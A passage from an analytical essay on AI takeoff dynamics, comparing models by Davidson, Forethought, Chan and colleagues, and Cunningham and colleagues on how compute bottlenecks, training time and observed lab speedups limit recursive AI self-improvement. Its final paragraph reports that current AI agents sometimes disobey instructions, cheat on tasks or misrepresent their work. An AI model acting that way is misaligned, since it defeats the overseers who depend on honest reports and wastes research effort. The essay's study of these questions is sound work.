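At ρ = −0.2, the first speedup is close to Forethought's median of 8, but progress then slows instead of accelerating. r stays above 1 after the jump only if ρ is above about −0.06. Davidson's preferred range is −0.2 to 0, so under these assumptions progress would not keep accelerating over most of that range. If better software reduced the compute needed to run experiments as fast as it reduced the compute needed to run agents, r would be about 2.4 for any ρ, and acceleration would be possible again. The disagreement between Epoch AI's writers and Forethought therefore depends at least as much on how quickly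 the compute needed for experiments falls as on σ.

Survey answers suggest that experiments may matter less to progress than they do in the simulation. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 guessed that they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that slowdown implies a weight of 0.22 on experiments, compared with 0.5 in the simulation. But the researchers were only imagining the loss of compute, and they may have underestimated how much their work depends on it.

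Davidson's own probability takes some of these limits into account. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 100,000-fold increase is about five years of progress. Interpolating between the simulation's odds for three and ten years gives a 43 percent chance of that much progress in one year. Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent falls just below that, as one would expect from an estimate that allows for a compute bottleneck.

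Chan and colleagues deliberately leave the bottleneck out of their calculation. They assume that labour grows in proportion to efficiency and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With their values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold in 17 months. If labour has a weight of 0.5 and experiments stay constant, the exponent on labour falls from 1.40 to 0.70, which is less than β, so each doubling takes 24 percent longer than the last.

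Their λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, with no penalty for duplicated work. Halving both λ and β leaves the returns the same but delays the tenfold speedup to about 32 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the historical estimates come from years of rapid growth in compute, which probably makes the returns look too high for a period of constant hardware. They call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed and say more data are needed to settle the question.

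There is some evidence that AI models are improving at research taste, which the AI Futures Project expects to drive the fastest takeoffs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, however, the acceleration fades and the lab needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

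Lifland's probabilities are higher than the model's, which are 26 percent for one year and 43 percent for three. He raised them partly because AI could automate hardware research and production, and because labs could turn to research that needs less compute. Both changes would loosen the limit on experiments. The model also lets the lab's compute grow during the takeoff, so its three-year figure isn't a forecast for a fixed stock of chips.

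*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models hardware research as well as software research. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that automating both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. A fixed stock of chips could still cap the speedup, because the finding depends on automated hardware research, which would let the stock grow.

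### Limits that more experiments would not lift

Time is a separate constraint. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) emphasises the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to a better successor. He shows that progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If it stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but each generation can't begin until the previous one is finished.

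Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every generation needs a new three-month run, a lab gets at most four generations a year, however many experiments it can run. It can shorten the training run by using more efficient software, but then it can't use the same gain to train a more capable model. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which some software progress goes into faster training, and its main conclusions held. Chan and colleagues mention another approach, which is to keep improving an existing model through post-training. They consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

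The scale of training may also limit what better algorithms can achieve. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case with capability

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² no matter how many discoveries the lab makes. If the lab then halved its training compute to pay for experiments, capability would fall to a quarter.

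This case simplifies Gundlach and colleagues' finding that large models benefit more from past discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the case may be too pessimistic because, while their compute was growing, labs had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at a constant scale and may have left many of them undiscovered. If the limit is real, though, fixed compute would cap progress by limiting final training runs, even if experiments and agents used no compute.

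### A threshold of 15 percent per capability point

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure whether AI already improves itself enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without growth in human labour or compute. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

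The observed gain appears to be smaller. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic staff reported about a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, while studies from around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't show a clear gain. A fourfold gain spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

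Even if it were accurate, overall research would speed up by less, because agents don't increase the compute available for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.5, a fourfold increase in labour makes research twice as fast, which is 4.4 percent per point. Scarce experiments affect the calculation mainly in this way.

Other assumptions could put the result above the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) while research inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed it, but the 4.4 percent estimate still would not. The recent gain per point could also be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be 19 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

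It seems right to treat the calculation as a way of identifying useful measurements, not as evidence that acceleration is far away. Whitfill and Cunningham take a similar view in a METR note about the paper. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The speedup so far

The pace of progress at Anthropic has increased far less than the amount of code. The company reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. In its November review, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had only about doubled over a year.

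Scarce experiments could explain much of this gap. If AI had multiplied research labour by four, as Anthropic's staff reported, then with α = 0.5 and constant experiment compute, research would be twice as fast under Cobb-Douglas, 1.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −1. These results are all close to METR's figure, but adding more labour could never raise the speedup above 2 at ρ = −1, while under Cobb-Douglas there is no ceiling. A twofold speedup therefore gives almost no information about how fast research could become with a thousand times the labour.

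The same gap could appear in a lab with plenty of experiment compute. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful code, and coding is only part of research. If coding is half of a researcher's job and complements the other half at ρ = −1, eight times as much code raises labour only 1.8-fold. Self-reported gains may also be too high. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

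OpenAI probably hadn't reached a hard ceiling on its speedup by the summer of 2026, since a lab at its ceiling would have no reason to give agents a rapidly growing share of research compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also at a record high in August. Neither fact shows that experiments were plentiful, since researchers might have run many more with more chips. OpenAI's description of a "compute-constrained world" refers to demand for its models outgrowing capacity, so it doesn't show how long its own researchers wait for a machine.

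More direct evidence indicates that the agents' own limitations still slow research. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on OpenAI's internal test of debugging research systems, up from 50 percent for GPT‑5.5. According to Chan and colleagues, the later GPT‑6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. They also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. An agent that misreports a result can waste the experiment as well as its own tokens, so it is hard to separate the effects of unreliable agents and scarce compute in figures for overall progress.
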